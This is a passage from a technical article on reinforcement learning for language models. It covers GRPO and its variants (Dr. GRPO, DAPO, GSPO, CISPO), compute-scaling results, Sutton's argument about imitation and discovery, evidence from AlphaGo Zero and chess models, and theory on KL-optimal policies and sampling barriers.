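Liu and colleagues argue that some of the growth in length comes from a fault in GRPO's objective, which divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens. If two wrong rollouts of 100 and 1,000 tokens both have an advantage of −0.58, each token gets a weight of −0.0058 in the short rollout and −0.00058 in the long one. GRPO therefore penalises each token of the long wrong answer only a tenth as much. The same division gives a short correct answer ten times as much reinforcement per token as one ten times its length.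 The policy gradually learns to favour short correct answers and long wrong ones.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives very hard and very easy questions more weight than they would have if training simply aimed to raise the average success rate. The division multiplies each reward's distance from the mean by two if four of eight rollouts are correct, by about three if only one of eight is, and by about eight if one of 64 is.

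Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", removes both divisions and instead scales every rollout by the same constant. This is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to an older method that compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group. Liu and colleagues also found the division by length in five open-source PPO programs, although PPO's formula does not contain it.

They tested the change on Qwen2.5-1.5B, also a pretrained model. With both algorithms, answers grew longer as rewards rose. Answers kept growing after rewards began to level off under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO, which also made wrong answers much shorter. Accuracy stayed about the same. Some of the extra length therefore seems to be useful reasoning and some a side effect of the formula. It is uncertain how far this applies to R1-Zero, because the objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length.

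### DAPO and entropy collapse

A policy can also lose variety during training. The usual measure of variety is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. If two tokens have a probability of 50% each, the entropy is 0.69. If one has 99% and the other 1%, it is 0.06. Entropy collapse is a sharp fall in the average entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities. The policy then writes almost the same answer every time, so most groups are entirely right or entirely wrong, and the model rarely tries anything that could teach it a different method.

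PPO's clipping, which GRPO inherited, contributes to this. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, if a token starts with a probability of 1%, its own term in the objective stops rewarding increases once the probability reaches 1.2%. A token that starts at 90% never reaches its limit, which would be 108%. Clipping therefore mainly holds back unlikely tokens, which lead to unusual answers.

*DAPO* (2025) gives the clipping range separate lower and upper limits, $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ and $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$, and raises the upper one. The effect compounds over many batches. If a token's probability starts at 1% and rises to its limit in each of ten batches, it ends at about 6% when $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ is 0.2 and about 14% when it is 0.3. The lower limit is unchanged, so training does not suppress unlikely tokens any faster.

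DeepSeek went much further in the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, where it set $\varepsilon$ to 10. A token could then become 11 times as probable before clipping took effect, and clipping set no lower limit on how far its probability could fall. Guo and colleagues explain that a small $\varepsilon$ can cut off the updates for many tokens and make the model worse, while a large one can make training unstable.

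DAPO also discards every group whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong, and draws new questions until the batch is full, so that no computing time goes into updates that teach the model nothing. But *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this steers training towards questions of medium difficulty. Every question gets the same number of rollouts, so the hard ones nearly always get only wrong answers and are discarded.

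That is a drawback if the aim is to teach a model things it can barely do. To address this, *Reinforce-Ada* adapts the number of rollouts to the question. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps DAPO's sampling but increases the advantage of correct answers to hard questions. Both methods make better use of rare successes, but they still need at least one success.

*Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises two further changes in DAPO. DAPO averages the loss over all the tokens in a group at once, so a token in a long rollout counts as much as one in a short rollout of the same question. It also applies a graded penalty to answers that run past the length limit, to make their rewards less noisy.

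### GSPO and whole-answer ratios

GRPO computes a probability ratio for each token, although the reward is given for the whole answer. Over thousands of tokens, a few extreme ratios can make the updates erratic. According to *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), a main aim of group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) was to stabilise the training of mixture-of-experts models. In these models, each token passes through only some of the network's parts. A small update can change which parts handle a token, so the token's probability may jump.

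GSPO uses a single ratio for the whole rollout. As *HISPO* (2026) describes it, this is the geometric mean of the token ratios,

$$s_i = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\rho_{i,t}\right)^{1/|y_i|},$$

and clipping then applies to the rollout as a unit. The root in the formula is necessary because small changes multiply. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more probable, the whole answer becomes about 21,000 times as probable, but $s_i$ is only 1.01. The mean also dampens outliers. In a rollout of 100 tokens, if one token's ratio is 3 and all the others are 1, $s_i$ is about 1.011.

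A drawback of GSPO is that, like GRPO with outcome rewards, it cannot distinguish good steps from bad ones within an answer. It is also unclear which part of the method makes it effective. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* compared two versions on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. One multiplied the updates by $s_i$, and the other used $s_i$ only to decide what to clip. Their learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that clipping whole answers matters more than reweighting them.

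### Which versions developers use

By late 2025, large training runs typically kept GRPO's comparison within a group but changed much of the rest. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes several of these runs. The French company Mistral, for its Magistral model, and the Chinese company MiniMax both dropped the KL penalty. Mistral also divided advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group. MiniMax replaced the clipped objective with a method called CISPO. PPO-style clipping gives no update to a token whose ratio has gone past the limit, whereas CISPO caps the token's weight and still includes it in the update. DAPO's higher upper clipping limit had become a common default.

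Liu and colleagues explain why developers can do without the KL penalty. A learned reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on, so the policy has to keep producing similar answers. A verifier that compares numbers works equally well on unfamiliar answers. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computing time the reference model uses, and removes one restraint on how far the policy can move from its starting point.

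Research published in 2026 still builds on the same family of algorithms. *Learning from Hard Prompts* uses GRPO, DAPO and GSPO as its three baselines. *ACLArena* (2026) uses GSPO at every stage of training agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. *Glasseek* (2026) bases its search-agent training on GSPO. Research papers are only weak evidence of how the largest companies train their newest models, since those companies have different budgets and don't always publish their methods.

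### What more computing power buys

Most of these revisions came from separate experiments with different models and budgets, so their effects are hard to compare. Khatri and colleagues tested many of them under the same conditions, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. Most runs took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and trained it on mathematics problems. The starting algorithm was GRPO with DAPO's clipping and no KL penalty. Every 100 steps, the model answered 1,000 held-out questions 16 times each, and its score was the average success rate.

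They found that the score $R$ followed an S-shaped curve as computing time $C$ increased:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting score and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing time needed to reach half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. If $B$ is 2, training for a third of $C_{\text{mid}}$ gives 10% of the total gain, and training for three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ gives 90%.

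The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first half of the run, and it closely predicted the scores in the second half. The run used their combined recipe, ScaleRL, which includes CISPO. ScaleRL's fitted curve levelled off at 0.61, higher than the curves for recipes based on the work of DeepSeek, Mistral and MiniMax.

When changes to the starting algorithm were tested one at a time, some clearly raised the ceiling. Replacing DAPO's objective with CISPO or GSPO raised it by a large margin. The program that writes rollouts and the program that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the ratios. Using 32-bit numbers in the last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Leaving out questions whose rollouts all scored the same also helped, as did retiring questions once the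 policy solved them at least 90% of the time.

Other choices had little effect. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, by the batch's, or not at all gave similar results, so one of the two faults that Dr. GRPO corrects hardly mattered here. Using 8 or 32 rollouts per question also made little difference when the total number of rollouts was fixed.

Khatri and colleagues then started from ScaleRL and undid one choice at a time. Most versions ended near the same ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they approached it. Going back to DAPO's objective, for example, lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77. Several of the changes seem to fix overlapping problems, so the benefit of one depends on which others are already in place. Larger batches, longer answers and a larger model did raise the ceiling under ScaleRL. A mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts passed the 8-billion-parameter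 model's final score with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute.

A fitted ceiling therefore applies only to one model, one set of questions and one training recipe. Like any accuracy score, it doesn't show whether the model has gained a new ability or become more reliable at what it could already do.

The S-shape is open to question. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau normally appears well after the point where most runs stop. Before the plateau, a formula with no ceiling, in which the score rises steadily with the logarithm of computing time, fits about as well as the S-curve. In mathematics, both formulas gave reliable predictions up to twice the computing time used for the fit, but predictions for coding and planning tasks varied more. If a run stops before its curve begins to flatten, its estimated ceiling depends heavily on which formula the researchers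 chose.

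## Why might learning from examples stop at what people already know?

DeepSeek left supervised fine-tuning out of R1-Zero because Guo and colleagues suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award, gives a general argument for that suspicion in *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a recorded talk from June 2026. He claims that a system that only learns from examples can't make discoveries in science or mathematics. Evidence from chess and biology contradicts part of his argument, but another part holds up.

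### Sutton's argument

Sutton begins with an old joke about a reviewer who calls a researcher's work both novel and good, then adds that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. He thinks the same is true of most generative AI, meaning systems that learn from many examples to produce similar text, images or video.

1. A model that learns from examples produces output that resembles them, with some variation because the program chooses partly at random.
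2. Output that follows the examples can be good, because people wrote good examples, but it isn't new.
3. Output that departs from the examples is new, but the departure is random, so there is no reason to expect it to be good.
4. Discovery requires variation, evaluation and selective retention: trying many things, finding out which ones work, and keeping those.
5. Supervised learning gives a model no way to evaluate what it generates, and without evaluation there is nothing to select.
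6. A model that has only learned from examples therefore can't make discoveries by itself.

The joke is about a model's output, while the three requirements for discovery are about the process that produces it, and the two don't fit together perfectly. Sutton says that generative AI is never novel and good at the same time, yet he also says of a new idea that "if its value is unrecognized then it flickers away and is lost", which implies that the idea had value. He probably means that a pure imitator may produce something new and good by luck but has no way to recognise it.

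Existing knowledge can guide variation. As Sutton points out, a good scientist doesn't choose theories at random, although some uncertainty must remain or there would be nothing to discover. Imitation is therefore still important, because it narrows the search. Uniform guessing would need about 10²⁵⁰ attempts to find one particular 50-token solution. If pretraining narrows each token to two equally likely choices, the number drops to about 10¹⁵. With an average of 1.2 choices per token, it is about 9,000, which a computer can manage.

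A person can do the evaluation. Someone who asks a model for a dozen pictures and keeps the best one has completed all three steps, with the model supplying only the variation. Sutton is more interested in evaluation by a clear goal, such as checkmate or a finished proof, because a system can then run the whole process without a person. GRPO with a verifier also has all three steps, in its rollouts, rewards and updates.

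One could object that supervised learning does evaluate, since it computes an error for every prediction. But the error measures only disagreement with the examples. Suppose that in some chess position 40% of the players in the training data find the best move, and 20% choose each of three worse moves. If $q_i$ is the share of players who choose move $i$ and $p_i$ is the model's probability for it, the average penalty is

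$$-\sum_i q_i \log p_i.$$

A model that reproduces the players' percentages has a penalty of 1.33. A model that gives the best move 99% and splits the remaining 1% evenly among the others has a penalty of 3.43. The second model plays better chess, but training would push it back towards the players' percentages.

Sutton also thinks the training procedure has too little variation. Backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, starts from small random values and adds no further randomness of its own. He connects this with networks' tendency to lose their ability to learn over time. His group's remedy is to periodically reset little-used neurons to small random values. This might help a network keep learning, but it wouldn't supply the missing evaluation.

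### The case for learning from experience

Sutton had already made a broader case with David Silver, who played a leading part in AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that AI systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Silver and Sutton expect human data to run short because developers have used up, or soon will, most of the high-quality text that can improve a strong model, and because new theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie outside existing data by definition. They write that imitation alone "likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence in many important subjects.

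Silver and Sutton also worry that a model will inherit mistaken ways of thinking. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, one trained on reasoning from 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by testing their ideas against the world, and they think a system that can't do so becomes an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge. In 2026 Silver gave the simpler example of a model trained in a world where everyone thinks the Earth is flat.

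The example is persuasive about what such a model would say by default, but it is less clear that the model could never do better, because people record observations as well as beliefs. Flat-Earthers might write that ships disappear hull first, or that noon shadows differ in length between distant cities. The data would then contain evidence for the right conclusion even if nobody had stated it. If nobody had recorded any such observation, reasoning about the text could not settle the matter, and someone would have to make new observations.

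Silver and Sutton apply the same criticism to reinforcement learning from human feedback. If a person judges an answer by how good it looks, the model can't learn a strategy that the person fails to appreciate. The standard example is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee. Expert commentators thought the move was a mistake, but it proved key to winning. Kahn (2026) notes in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI* that human raters might have given it a thumbs-down. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000, but chose it because it also estimated which moves led to wins.

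Silver and Sutton want rewards that come from consequences, such as exam results for a language tutor or measured strength for a new material. A verifier for mathematics only partly qualifies. It does not rely on a rater who might fail to appreciate a good answer, but usually somebody had to know the answer beforehand. Silver and Sutton still count DeepSeek's work as a success for self-generated data, alongside AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned from its own attempts at formal proofs.

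The most radical version of this view is that AI should discard human knowledge and learn from scratch. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, attributes this position to reinforcement learning purists such as Silver. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company committed to reinforcement learning. Kahn reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. The best evidence for learning from scratch still comes from board games.

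### AlphaGo Zero against human data

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver and colleagues directly compared learning from people with learning from experience. Their program AlphaGo Zero started from the rules of Go and random play, and learned only by playing against itself. They also trained a network of the same design on records of human games.

Each network took a board position as input, gave every possible move a probability and estimated who would win. Each was paired with a search procedure that explored likely continuations before choosing a move. Both players had the same thinking time, so the main difference was the source of their training games.

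AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulated continuations for every move of its practice games. The search usually found better moves than the network's first guess, so training moved the network's probabilities towards the choices of the search, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result. Apart from a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large, the quantity it minimised was

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a.$$

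Here $z$ is the result of the game (+1 for a win and −1 for a loss), $v$ is the network's estimate of that result, $\pi_a$ is how often the search chose move $a$, and $p_a$ is the network's probability for that move. The second part of the formula has the same form as the penalty used to train a network to imitate human players. AlphaGo Zero was in a sense an imitator too, but it imitated a search that its own games had helped to improve, and the rules of Go determined who won those games.

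The network trained on human games predicted about 54% of professional players' moves correctly, compared with about 49% for the self-taught network. Yet AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within 24 hours of starting to learn. After 72 hours and 4.9 million practice games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. That version had learned first from human games and then from self-play, but its design also differed from AlphaGo Zero's, so the starting data alone can't explain the score.

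AlphaGo Zero discovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use. Later in training, it favoured some variations that people hadn't known. Training a network only to match records of human games would not have rewarded that change.

This is strong evidence that matching people and playing well are different goals, and that pursuing the first can hold back the second. Some of the difference may come from the quantity of games rather than the quality of human play, since AlphaGo Zero generated far more games than the human archive held. Silver and Sutton would reply that this is one of their points, since a program can always play more games and people can't quickly produce more good data.

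Go is also unusually well suited to learning from scratch. The rules determine exactly who won, and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. One side wins every game, so even two very weak players produce something to learn from. Even R1-Zero, by contrast, relied on its pretraining. A language model with no knowledge of mathematics would get every problem in a difficult set wrong, leaving GRPO with nothing to reinforce.

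### A chess model that outplayed its data

The strongest evidence that a model can outperform the people it learns from comes from chess. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang and colleagues trained one language model on the written moves of games by players rated up to 1,000, and another on games by players rated up to 1,300. When the researchers sampled moves at a low temperature, both models played at a level of around 1,500. The models were trained without a reward for winning and did no search.

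Temperature is a setting that controls how random the sampling is. If the model gives move $i$ the probability $p_i$, then sampling at temperature $T$ chooses it with probability

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, the program almost always chooses the most probable move. A model that has learned from many players gives each move a probability roughly equal to the share of players who would choose it, so low-temperature sampling works like a vote in which the most popular move wins.

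The vote improves play when people's mistakes differ. In the position described earlier, 40% of players find the best move and the others split evenly among three worse ones. The best move wins the vote even though most players miss it. If the other 60% all make the same tempting mistake, that mistake wins instead. The table shows the probability that the model plays the best move in each situation.

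| Temperature | Mistakes split three ways | Everyone else makes the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 1.7% |

Zhang and colleagues proved that lowering the temperature was essential in their setting. Suppose $k$ players of equal weight contribute to the data, and a perfect imitator learns the average of their behaviour, $\bar f$. If $R$ is the expected score on positions drawn from the same mix for every player, then

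$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

An average can't exceed its largest member, so at a temperature of 1 the imitator can't beat the best player it learned from. This limit doesn't apply at a low temperature. The vote can also pool different kinds of expertise. If one player understands endgames and the rest guess, their guesses spread across different moves while the expert consistently adds weight to the right one.

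Small improvements on each move add up over a game. A player who blunders on one move in ten has about a 1.5% chance of getting through 40 moves without a blunder. If voting reduces the rate to one in a hundred, the chance rises to 67%. The model can therefore play a game that none of its sources would be likely to play, even if weak players often choose each of its moves.

But a third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, did not play better than those players. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the games. Better players make fewer mistakes and presumably share more of the ones they do make, so a vote has less to correct. Voting can't help where nearly everyone is wrong. If 90% of a model's sources call the Earth flat, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of that answer to almost 99%.

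*Transcendence* shows that an imitator's output can be better than that of its best source. In chess, the improvement came from removing randomness, whereas in Sutton's joke only adding randomness can produce something beyond the data. But the gain in chess resembles sharpening, because the model already gives the good move a substantial probability. Taking the most common of several answers helped R1-Zero on AIME 2024 for a similar reason.

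### New truths from old examples

A model can also produce something both new and good by combining sources. Suppose one traveller writes that village A lies north of village B, and another writes that B lies north of village C. It follows that A lies north of C, even if nobody wrote that down. A model that has learned to draw this kind of inference can state the fact by following its training, without a lucky random choice.

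Sutton could answer that this isn't discovery, because he requires some uncertainty about where the answer lies, and here the answer follows at once from the premises. That is a reasonable definition, but he would be giving up the claim that output is never both novel and good. The concession is large in mathematics, where every theorem follows from axioms already in textbooks. The statement of a new theorem is not in human data, and the difficulty is finding a route to it from the axioms.

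Scientists often need an experiment to find out whether a new idea is right. If one paper reports that a drug blocks an enzyme, and another reports that a disease depends on that enzyme, a model might generate the idea of treating the disease with the drug. The idea may be new and sensible, but only an experiment can show whether the drug works.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a harder case for Sutton. He lists it among systems that have found things both novel and good. Yet it learned mainly from protein structures that experimenters had already determined, and it then predicted structures that nobody had measured. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* attributes an evaluation loop to all the systems on the list. AlphaFold does estimate how accurate each prediction is likely to be,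 but it learned to do this from known structures too, and it doesn't test its predictions on real proteins.

AlphaFold succeeds because it generalises, meaning that the pattern it learned from its examples also holds for new cases. The joke leaves out generalisation by treating everything a model produces as either a copy or an accident. It is hard to know in advance how far a pattern will extend, so people find out by checking. Laboratories can check AlphaFold's predictions by measuring structures that were not in its training data.

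### What counts as a language model?

Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on language processing, replied to Sutton that the argument narrows what counts as a language model. It's a fair complaint. Sutton counts large language models as part of generative AI, but he allows that developers have extended some of them beyond supervised learning, and he says his limitation applies only to the extent that a model relies on supervised learning alone. His list of systems capable of discovery includes AlphaProof and Claude Code, a programming tool built on Anthropic's language models.

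With these exceptions, the argument covers far fewer systems than its opening suggests. It excludes models such as DeepSeek-R1 because they have had a great deal of reinforcement learning. The claim also risks becoming true by definition if every language model that discovers something stops counting as generative AI. To avoid that, one has to describe a model's training before looking at its results.

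The test that matters for Sutton's argument is whether something other than agreement with people decides which answers the model should repeat. A method's name is a poor guide to whether it meets this test, as Li and Liu's argument about fine-tuning would suggest. Rejection sampling fine-tuning is supervised, yet it includes variation, evaluation and retention. Reinforcement learning that rewards resemblance to a human answer would have little independent evaluation.

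Sutton also argues that language models can't learn on the job and will need a new architecture to do so, according to Dwarkesh's summary in *Richard Sutton*, the page for a 2025 interview. The usual kind of reinforcement learning doesn't fully answer this separate complaint. A model trained with GRPO retains what it learned from its rollouts, but its parameters normally stop changing when training ends. If it then finds a useful method in one conversation, it won't have that method in the next unless someone saves the text or trains the model on it.

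### Where imitation has no test of its own

Sutton goes too far when he says that supervised pretraining leaves a model "no way at runtime to evaluate what it generates". Models also learn to imitate the reviews, corrections and worked checks in their training text, which would explain the self-correction that Liu and colleagues found in base models.

The usefulness of such a copied check depends on what it checks against. A model that has learned to test a solution by substituting it back into the equation can do the same for an equation that nobody has solved. If its arithmetic is correct, the result is as sound as if a person had done it. But a model that has learned to judge claims about the Earth by what most authors believe will reject a true claim if most authors think it is false. Imitation doesn't favour the sound test over the unsound one, because training rewards a model for reproducing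 whichever one people use.

A narrower version of Sutton's argument still holds. Learning from examples can produce statements that are both new and true, and sometimes better performance than any of the people who supplied the examples, but it has no test of its own for whether a new statement is true. When people make different mistakes, a vote among them can replace such a test, and in mathematics a checking method taken from the examples may do the same. If most people would wrongly reject a claim and no recorded method can settle it, the claim has to be checked against something outside the examples.

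A verdict of that kind is easiest to get in a closed domain with fixed rules. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist of science Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries there, including some that people lack the speed or endurance to make. He doubts that this extends to the frontier of science, where researchers first have to agree on what counts as data. His example is BACON, a program from the 1980s that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON worked from figures that already fitted the laws, so people had already done the hard work of separating the data from the noise. Collins's objection therefore applies to a program with a good test as much as to one that imitates people, because somebody still had to choose its data.

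## What can a reward signal add, in theory?

A verifier provides the outside test that imitation lacks, but it only scores each rollout 1 or 0. How much a model can learn from these scores depends mainly on how often it already succeeds. The mathematics is easiest to follow if we first ignore the difficulty of finding a correct answer.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Suppose that training could find the best possible policy for a single question $x$. "Best" means the highest average reward after subtracting the KL penalty, so the policy should maximise

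$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by an exponential of the reward, then divides by a constant $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

We can see why by rearranging this formula to express $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in terms of $\pi^*$ and substituting the result into the objective. The rewards cancel, which leaves $\beta\log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match, so $\pi^*$ maximises the objective.

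With a 0/1 reward, the formula multiplies every correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and every wrong answer by 1. If the reference model succeeds with probability $p_{\text{ref}}$ and the best policy with probability $p^*$, then

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}.$$

*DeepSeekMath* sets the penalty weight $\beta$ to 0.04. At that value, the best policy's odds of success are $e^{25}$, or about 7 × 10¹⁰, times the reference model's. If the reference model answers a question correctly once in a million attempts, the best policy fails on it about once in 72,000. With the weaker penalty that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the multiplier has 435 digits. The penalty therefore does almost nothing to stop a rare answer from becoming the usual one.

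The formula does keep the relative probabilities of correct answers fixed, because it multiplies them all by the same factor. If the reference model's correct solutions to 47 × 53 use long multiplication 99 times for every time they use 50² − 3², the best policy's do too. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the best policy becomes the reference model with its wrong answers removed. Sampling the reference model repeatedly and keeping only the answers the verifier accepts would give the same results. For a question considered on its own, this is the clearest theoretical support for the view that reinforcement learning only sharpens the model's existing distribution.

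GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the exact formula. Mroueh analysed a version in which each round of training reaches its own best policy before the next round begins. The success rate after round $n$ then satisfies

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+c}}\right),$$

where $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The square root is never much more than 0.5, so the exponent is at least about twice as large as before. At $\beta = 0.04$ the smallest possible multiplier is about 5 × 10²¹. Mroueh proves that if the success rate starts between 0 and 1 and settles down, it settles above its starting value. A rate of exactly zero stays at zero.

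Mroueh's analysis leaves out clipping, uses the exact KL divergence and lets the policy change on each question independently. Real training improves the model much less than this analysis predicts. Mroueh trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, using groups of 16 and a $\beta$ of 0.1. One pass through the training questions raised the average success rate on 1,319 test questions from 21% to 37.5%. The formula puts the optimum above 99.99% for any question that the model initially answered correctly at least 2% of the time, so something other than the penalty limited the improvement.

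### The sampling barrier

The formula gives the end point of training, but GRPO has to reach it using rollouts. If each rollout has a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, only about one in 15,600 groups of 64 will contain a correct answer. In the other groups every answer is wrong, so the model has nothing to reinforce. R1-Zero's whole run took 198 hours and used about 5.3 million rollouts, so if every question had been this hard, DeepSeek could have expected about five correct answers.

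Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, express this difficulty as a coverage coefficient:

$$C = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

$C$ measures how much more often the best policy gives an answer than the reference model does. If the one-in-a-million question has a single correct answer, $C$ is about a million, because the best policy gives that answer almost every time. Informally, $C$ is the number of answers one has to draw from the reference model to get a good one by chance.

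Foster and colleagues count separately how many answers an algorithm draws from the model and how many it sends to the scorer. GRPO scores every rollout, so its two counts are equal. An algorithm that deliberately looks for unfamiliar answers can send far fewer to the scorer, even when coverage is poor. But Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that scores only a small share of the possible answers has to draw roughly $C$ answers from the model, unless the penalty or the size of the model sets a lower limit.

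The proof uses one question with one hidden good answer. An algorithm can try parameter settings blindly until one makes the answer likely, but the number of settings to try grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Otherwise it has to keep sampling from the reference model until the answer appears.

The SpannerSampling algorithm draws many answers and sends a pair to the scorer only if it differs enough from the pairs already scored. This saves a lot of time when scoring is slow, as it can be with a formal proof checker, but it doesn't make good answers any less rare. The theory covers a simple kind of model, equivalent to a network in which only the last layer can change.

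Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, reach a similar conclusion for another simplified model. If the base model gives the correct response a probability of $\alpha$, a variant of the basic reinforcement learning update can raise this to $1-\varepsilon$ after a number of scored answers roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

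If the base model gives the correct answer one time in a million and the target is 99%, the first term is a million and the second is 100. Almost all the scored answers are therefore needed to find the correct answer rather than to make it reliable. If the base model assigns almost no probability to the correct response, the number of scored answers needed may grow exponentially with the response's length, however the base model was trained. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the base model barrier.

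### Splitting a task into stages

Long tasks make the barrier worse because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) examines how a reward that arrives only at the end can train a model on such tasks. One solution is to reward progress along the way.

Suppose a task has six steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten. It gets all six right once in a million attempts. If a verifier checks each step, the model needs about ten attempts to get the first step right. Once training has made that step reliable, it needs about ten more to get the second right, and so on. Getting each of the six steps right for the first time therefore takes about 60 attempts, though making each step reliable takes further training.

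The steps have to become very reliable before the model can chain them. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a chain of six succeeds only 53% of the time, but raising each step to 99% raises the chain to 94%.

Process supervision is one way to create stages, because it rewards each step. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that such rewards can remove the exponential dependence on response length. Learning then depends on how likely the base model is to choose each correct token, rather than how likely it is to write the entire correct response. With two equally likely choices per token, the model would write a correct 50-token solution about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, but it would choose each correct token half the time.

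Foster and colleagues obtain a similar improvement without assuming a scorer for every step. Their algorithm restarts from partial answers and learns to estimate how promising each one is. It relies on the strong assumption that the value of a partial answer follows a simple formula in features the algorithm can observe. This assumption fails when a correct first half looks no more promising than a wrong one.

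A developer can also begin training on shorter problems. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this approach for tasks that repeatedly apply one unknown rule. One example is a clock that starts at 3 o'clock and moves forward by each number in a long list. Each step depends only on the current time and the next number, so any stretch of the list is a shorter problem of the same kind.

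The algorithm cuts a long problem into blocks. For the first block, the reference model generates guesses at the computation's end point until the verifier accepts one. The accepted guess becomes the starting point for the second block, and the process continues through the remaining blocks. The algorithm then trains the model on the blocks with reinforcement learning, combines several trained versions by vote to reduce errors, and runs the combined model on one block after another.

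With six blocks and a one-in-ten chance of getting each block right, the direct method may need about a million attempts per problem. Guessing block by block needs about 60 attempts to find all the intermediate results. Rajaraman and colleagues call this effect "coverage expansion", because practice on short problems brings long ones within the model's reach. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026), the first part of the series, had left this open, and its method dropped problems that were too hard for the reference model.

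The verifier checks only where a block ends, so the model can arrive at the right time on the clock by making two mistakes that cancel out. Training on that rollout would reinforce both mistakes. Rajaraman and colleagues say most of the technical work went into handling this problem.

The result shows how to overcome the base model barrier for tasks of this kind, but it depends on how easily they divide into stages. In these tasks, the same rule applies at every step, chance plays no part, and the verifier can check any intermediate result. Staging then greatly reduces the search. A mathematical proof rarely divides so neatly, because someone or something has to think of a useful intermediate claim, and a verifier that has only the final number can't confirm it.

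### Learning across questions

Both the formula for the best policy and the proof about the hidden answer deal with one question at a time. A language model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update on one changes its answers to others. If training takes a small step of size $\eta$ on a rollout $y$ for question $x$, the log-probability of an answer $y'$ to another question $x'$ changes by about

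$$\eta\, A(x,y)\;\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x').$$

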